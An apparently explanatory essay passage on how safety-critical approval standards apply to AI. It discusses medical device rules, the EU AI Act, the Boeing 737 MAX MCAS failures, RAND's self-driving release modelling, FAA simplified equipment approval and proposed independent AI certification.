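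"Fully" and "independently" are demanding conditions. A mechanic who checks one answer in 20 has not verified the output fully, and asking the same model again is not independent verification. In the case Pan and colleagues describe, a technician followed an outdated repair procedure. To meet both conditions, the technician would have had to compare it with the current approved manual. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the tool saves no time and staff will be tempted to stop checking. The principle therefore suits tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as writing machine-checkable proofs.

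### Building on another company's model

A company that makes a regulated device may want to use a general-purpose model as one component. IEC 62304, the medical software standard, has rules for "software of unknown provenance". This means software that its developer did not write for a medical device, or that lacks adequate development records, and a commercial language model would normally fit the description. For software in the two higher safety classes, the device maker has to:

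1. specify what the component must do and how well
2. specify the hardware and software it needs to run
3. record its exact version
4. work out how its failure could contribute to harm, using the supplier's published list of known faults
5. plan how to assess updates and what to do when the supplier stops supporting it

These steps are routine for a database program, but not for a hosted language model, which can change while keeping the same version name. Suppliers publish test scores and describe general weaknesses, but a model has no list of faults in the usual sense, because nobody knows all the inputs that produce wrong answers.

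The FDA's discussion paper puts the burden on the device maker, which must evaluate the finished device and not just the model inside it. To help with the missing information, the agency suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it a confidential file, which device makers could then refer to in their applications. Innolitics lists what the FDA would like to see in it:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
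- known failures in healthcare
- test results for different groups of patients
- built-in safeguards
- a commitment to give notice of updates
- whether records of the model's activity are available

The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such details. Device makers can make up for some of the missing information by testing. For example, a maker that doesn't know whether a public set of medical questions was in the training data can write new questions and keep them private. But testing can't reveal what changes the supplier plans to make.

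Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that doctors' organisations want developers to carry the responsibility for generative devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Ordinary commercial terms instead leave the customer to judge the outputs. If developers carried that responsibility, a device maker would answer to hospitals for a model whose supplier promises it very little.

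### A ban or a limited role

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous systems, would keep generative AI out of this work. In a 2025 paper quoted in *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), Cummings calls it "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". Cummings is writing mainly about weapons, and proposes a ban on using generative AI to control them until engineers can model and predict when it will make things up. Without such predictions, engineers can't estimate how often a dangerous error will occur or design for it.

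Dai and colleagues agree that current models are unreliable as autonomous operators. They point out that an instruction in a prompt is not an enforceable limit, because the model may not follow it. They would still let a model propose actions under a form of runtime assurance, in which a separate system enforces fixed limits. The more freedom the model has, the stricter this structure must be. Their proposal is a design and a research agenda, so it does not yet show that such a system would be safe enough in a hospital or an aircraft.

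UpDoc is a real example of a system that gives its language model a limited role. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the model cannot invent one, but it could still pass the wrong input to the algorithm. If a patient says "180" and the model records a glucose reading of 80, a check for impossible values would miss the error because 80 is also plausible. The designers could have the app repeat the number and ask the patient to confirm it, which would catch many of these errors but not all.

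Cummings's position is most convincing when nobody can write a simple check for a dangerous output or there is no time to apply one. A draft radiology report that leaves out a small tumour looks just like a correct report on a healthy patient. A limited role is easier to defend when designers can list and block the dangerous outputs, or when the model only adds a second check to work that people already do, as in Nairobi. A complete ban would have denied those clinics a tool that reduced errors.

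### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also makes obligations depend on what a system is for. AI counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. The act lists other high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

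Amendments in 2026 delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's existing medical-device rules continue to apply in the meantime. Aviation is handled separately, because Article 108 brings the act's requirements into aviation law.

Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on their models information about what the models can and cannot do. This makes part of the FDA's voluntary file compulsory in Europe. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a doctor asks it a question, but an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients could therefore be responsible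 for evidence that only the chatbot's developer has.

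## Do strict approval standards make people safer?

A hospital that can't get this evidence may have to do without the chatbot. The rule protects patients if the chatbot would have sent home people who needed urgent care, but harms them if it would have spotted urgent cases that tired staff missed. Nobody has run an experiment that measures both effects, so arguments for and against strict standards depend on indirect evidence, mostly from aircraft and cars.

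### How much credit the standards deserve

The best argument for strict standards is how rarely airliners crash. Leaving aside small commuter aircraft, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one passenger.

Supporters add that a rigorous process removes design errors that tests would miss. In 2015, the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose its main electrical power if it stayed switched on for 248 days. A counter in the software that controlled the generators would overflow, apparently because it counted hundredths of a second and could go no higher than 2³¹:

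2³¹ / (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.6 days

No test flight lasts long enough to expose the fault, but a reviewer who asked how large the counter could grow might find it in minutes. The example is also evidence against the approval process, because the fault still reached aircraft in service. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory before any aircraft lost power because of it.

A proper experiment would have some companies write airliner software under DO-178C and others write it without, then compare the accidents. No regulator would allow this, and comparing existing types of flying is a poor substitute. AVweb's *What AoA Indicators Don’t Do That They Should* puts the fatal accident rate in general aviation, which is mostly private flying in small aircraft, at about one per 100,000 hours. That is far higher than the airlines' rate. Small aircraft meet looser standards, but their pilots also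 tend to have less training and often fly alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the standards.

The causes of accidents suggest that much of the improvement came from something other than strict approval standards. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry, cited in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), found that human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents. In the February 2009 crash, the captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning, and the United States then tightened its rules on pilots' experience and rest. The January 2025 accident was a collision with an army helicopter.

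If software causes few accidents, the standards may be working, or careful companies might have written good software without them. Rushby credits both the standards and the companies' care. The standards probably prevent some accidents, but nobody knows how many. The airlines' safety record is better evidence that the whole system works than that any one part of it does, so an AI company that copied only the software process could not expect the same results.

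### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people, if the humans whom a machine would replace are worse at the job. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, made this case for self-driving cars. They compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the research organisation where both worked, describes two of the 500 futures they examined:

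| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing the cars early saves about 520,000 more lives than waiting for better ones, even though buyers adopt the better cars faster. Early release saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of the 500 modeled futures, and in the long term in all of them.

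The first self-driving cars contribute little to this total. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save about 370 lives a year if they covered a tenth of all miles, while cars that are 90% safer would save about 26,600 if they covered 80%. Early release saves more lives mainly because widespread use starts sooner, and because Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster when they drive more miles.

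The long-term result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Every car in the comparison is already safer than the average driver when it goes on sale, so each mile it takes over saves lives on average. RAND also explains that users supply the rates at which people adopt the cars and the cars improve. The model does not predict these rates, but calculates the deaths that follow from them. During the research, Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

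Events since 2017 suggest that self-driving cars may not need mass release to become much safer. Waymo expanded one city at a time and reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Gradual release still puts imperfect cars on public roads, but it limits how many people they can harm while they improve.

A regulator would also have to know that a car is 10% safer. To have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, the test must cover enough miles for human drivers to cause this many deaths:

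((1.64 + 0.84 × √0.9) / 0.1)² ≈ 600

At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 55 billion miles, or more than 250 years of driving at Waymo's 2026 pace. Injury crashes are much more common, so about 160 million miles would be enough to show a 10% reduction in those. The regulator would then have to assume that deaths fall too.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

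The first self-driving cars may fail in ways that human drivers don't. A faulty update can reach every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas a drunk driver endangers the people on one road. The fleet's average safety record before the update would not reveal this risk. Suppose self-driving cars cover a tenth of US miles, and an update makes them ten times as dangerous as human drivers for one week. They would cause about 640 more deaths than human drivers would have, which is more than the number of lives they would save in a year and a half of driving the same share of miles if they were 10% safer than human drivers.

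The deaths may also fall on different people. Roughly 30% of US road deaths involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, the death rate for sober driving is about 30% below the average. A car 10% safer than average would then be more dangerous than a typical sober driver. It would save lives by replacing drunk drivers, but it would put sober buyers, and possibly the pedestrians on their routes, at greater risk. A regulator might still accept this trade, but the people put at greater risk could fairly object.

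Kalra was concerned that the public could lose trust in self-driving cars after one crash, and that the backlash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She therefore thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly safer than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

The harm done by delay depends on what people have now. IDx-DR misses about one case in eight, but many of its patients would otherwise have no eye examination, so some of them could have lost their sight during a long wait for a better version. Airline travel is already very safe, so a new cockpit function could reduce passengers' safety much more than it could improve it. This justifies a longer wait.

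### The Boeing 737 MAX

Waiting for approval protects people only if the approval process finds the danger. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules, yet two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, to counter this by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two sensors measured it, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the reading stayed too high, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

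Boeing had rated unintended activation of MCAS as only a "major" hazard because it expected pilots to respond at once. Its engineers checked this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor, according to the NTSB. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the most urgent problem among several alarms.

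Boeing had evidence that pilots might take too long to respond to MCAS. CBS News reports that one of Boeing's test pilots needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to it in a simulator in 2012, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. On both flights that crashed, the first MCAS command lasted nine or ten seconds, so a pilot as slow as the test pilot would not have responded before it ended.

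Three crews faced the fault in service. The first recovered after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them which switches to use. The next day, a different crew on the same aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The third crew, in Ethiopia, apparently used the right switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. They seem to have turned the system back on shortly before the crash.

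The severity class also allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, because the FAA's ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic failure conditions. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and reassessed the hazard in the simulator, but kept the same class. An employee questioned its use of one sensor that year. After the crashes, the FAA required MCAS to use both sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

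Boeing employees did part of the certification work for the FAA. Good Morning America reports that critics saw this as a conflict of interest, while the FAA's head denied that the system was broken. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it considers too close to Boeing. It also concludes that Boeing played down MCAS to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

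Ending delegation might not have been enough, because an FAA engineer who reviewed every document Boeing submitted might still not have seen the ten-second result. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes the committee's finding that employees did not share the result because no rule specifically required them to.

### Which lessons apply to AI

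AI developers often assume, as Boeing did, that people will catch a system's errors. If a company rates its scan reader as low-risk because a radiologist will catch the errors, that rating is only as reliable as the company's evidence that radiologists do catch them. Unlike Boeing's simulation, the company's tests should include everything else that would be happening when the software fails. The company should also have to disclose unfavourable results, and repeat the hazard assessment whenever it gives the software more to do.

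The technical fix for MCAS is harder to apply to neural networks. MCAS was conventional software that did what its designers had specified, and engineers could state exactly which sensor reading would trigger it. Once they knew about the problem, they could program the system to compare two sensors and switch MCAS off if the readings disagreed. The developer of a neural network may not know which images will cause errors, and a second network used as a check may make the same errors.

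Investigators also noticed the aviation error quickly, because the flight recorder from each crash had stored the sensor readings and the pilots' actions. Regulators grounded the whole fleet within days of the second crash. When a diagnostic program misses tumours, there is no crash to investigate, and the hospital may not have recorded which version it used.

The existing ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out the original design of the 737 MAX if Boeing had classified the hazard correctly, so the case is a poor argument for weaker standards. It better supports checking the assumptions that determine which rules apply. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA for better methods of testing how pilots respond to failures.

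### An easier path for small aircraft

For small aircraft, the FAA has accepted part of the argument about the harm caused by delay. The clearest example is the indicator for angle of attack, the measurement whose faulty readings triggered MCAS. Accident data showed that loss of control in flight was the leading cause of fatal accidents in general aviation. According to *Flying* magazine, a group of officials and industry experts concluded that angle-of-attack indicators could prevent many of these accidents by showing pilots how close the wing was to a stall. But the usual approvals made such equipment expensive, so many owners flew without it.

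The FAA simplified approval for these indicators in 2014 and extended the idea to other equipment in 2016. FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) covers small aeroplanes and helicopters but excludes airliners and unmanned aircraft. The reasoning works roughly as follows:

1. No rule requires the equipment, so the aircraft is already legal without it.
2. The applicant assumes that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is.
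3. The applicant shows that the failure would have no worse than a minor effect, including when the equipment gives misleading information.
4. If the expected safety benefit outweighs the remaining risk, the FAA can accept an industry standard and the maker's own statement of compliance.

The maker must also tell pilots not to use the equipment in place of a required instrument. Equipment whose failure could have worse effects must go through the ordinary safety assessment.

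This approach avoids the hardest question about AI, which is how often it will fail. A false angle-of-attack reading moved the tail on the MAX, but on a small aircraft with a separate indicator it only shows the pilot a wrong value. An AI function that gave optional advice might qualify on similar reasoning if pilots treated it that way, but they may not. If a pilot looks outside less often because the aircraft has a traffic detector, the detector's failure becomes more dangerous, even if it is labelled optional.

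The new path is faster and cheaper for simple products. A maker of sun visors told the FAA's safety magazine that its first approval took six weeks, compared with 18 months to two years by the usual route. The maker of a small display for angle of attack, airspeed and other readings expected to cut the cost of bringing it to market by about 90%, though not necessarily the time. By February 2019, the FAA had issued about a dozen approvals, some for modest items such as USB chargers and tablet mounts. It did not allow autopilots that moved the main flight controls to use this path.

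It is much less clear whether the policy has saved lives. GAJSC (2017), the joint government and industry committee on small-aircraft safety, describes research that linked the indicators to lower pitch angles in flight. This suggests that pilots flew more cautiously, but the finding does not measure accidents. AVweb says the fatal accident rate is stuck at about one per 100,000 hours and argues that gadgets do little without better training. *Flying* reports that adoption of the indicators has declined.

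The equipment may have worked even if the overall accident rate stayed flat, because many aircraft don't have it. The FAA recommended a database to evaluate effectiveness "when practical", with the number of units shipped and user feedback, but neither would show how many accidents the equipment had prevented. By the same calculation as for cars, detecting a 10% drop in fatal accidents would take about 60 million flight hours in equipped aircraft, more than the entire US general aviation fleet flies in two years. The FAA would need to know which aircraft had the equipment and how many hours each one flew.

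### Certifying commercial AI

Most commercial AI has no regulator that could offer even an easier path to approval. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) propose independent certification as a partial answer. They reviewed ten existing laws, standards, tests and labels for AI and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

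Under their July 2026 proposal, a certifier with no financial conflict of interest would check four things:

- how the company manages its AI
- whether the system meets a minimum standard on risk
- whether it produces good results for people in actual use
- whether it continues to do so as the system and its surroundings change

Products with stronger evidence would earn a higher tier. The certifier would examine the whole deployed system, including its users and the organisation around it, not just the model.

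Papakonstantinou and colleagues think buyers would pay because they can't tell a careful company from one that only sounds careful. Economists call this a market for lemons, after bad used cars. If buyers can't identify the good cars, they won't pay extra for them, and sellers have less reason to offer them. Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, 73% expected companies that took responsible AI more seriously to earn more, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

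Their main precedent is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data. No law required it, but large buyers began to demand it, and suppliers had to comply or lose sales. Hospitals, insurers and government departments could make similar demands of AI suppliers. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 goes further by creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

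SOC 2 also shows the limits of certification. An auditor examines whether a company has suitable controls and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period, but this does not guarantee that nobody will steal the data. Once buyers require a certificate, many will check only that the seller has one, and sellers will have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that industry could capture the certifiers, and they call for public-interest governance and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent conclusions. Giving the same product to two certifiers would be a good test of consistency.

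The lowest tier is the most likely to certify a company's paperwork rather than its product. It would keep costs down by relying on evidence that many companies already produce, such as test results, incident records and risk management documents, but a company could have all of these and still make a poor product. The FAA's main objection to the draft aviation standard for machine learning is similar.

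Evidence of good results would improve certification for common, measurable outcomes. A certifier could check whether a customer-service agent resolves complaints, or whether clinics that use a diagnostic tool make fewer errors than similar clinics without it. Such evidence is less useful for rare disasters. A product could help thousands of people for years before its first fatal failure, and a certifier could learn little about that risk from its good results until then.

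The tiers could also hide a serious weakness if high marks for transparency or benefit made up for low marks on safety. The proposed minimum standard on risk could prevent this, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't say what failure rate it would allow or how many cases a certifier would have to examine. A hospital offered a certified scan reader would still need to ask how many cancers it had missed, out of how many, and at which hospitals. If the certifier had never counted the missed cancers, the hospital would learn about the company's procedures from the certificate but almost nothing about the risk to its patients.
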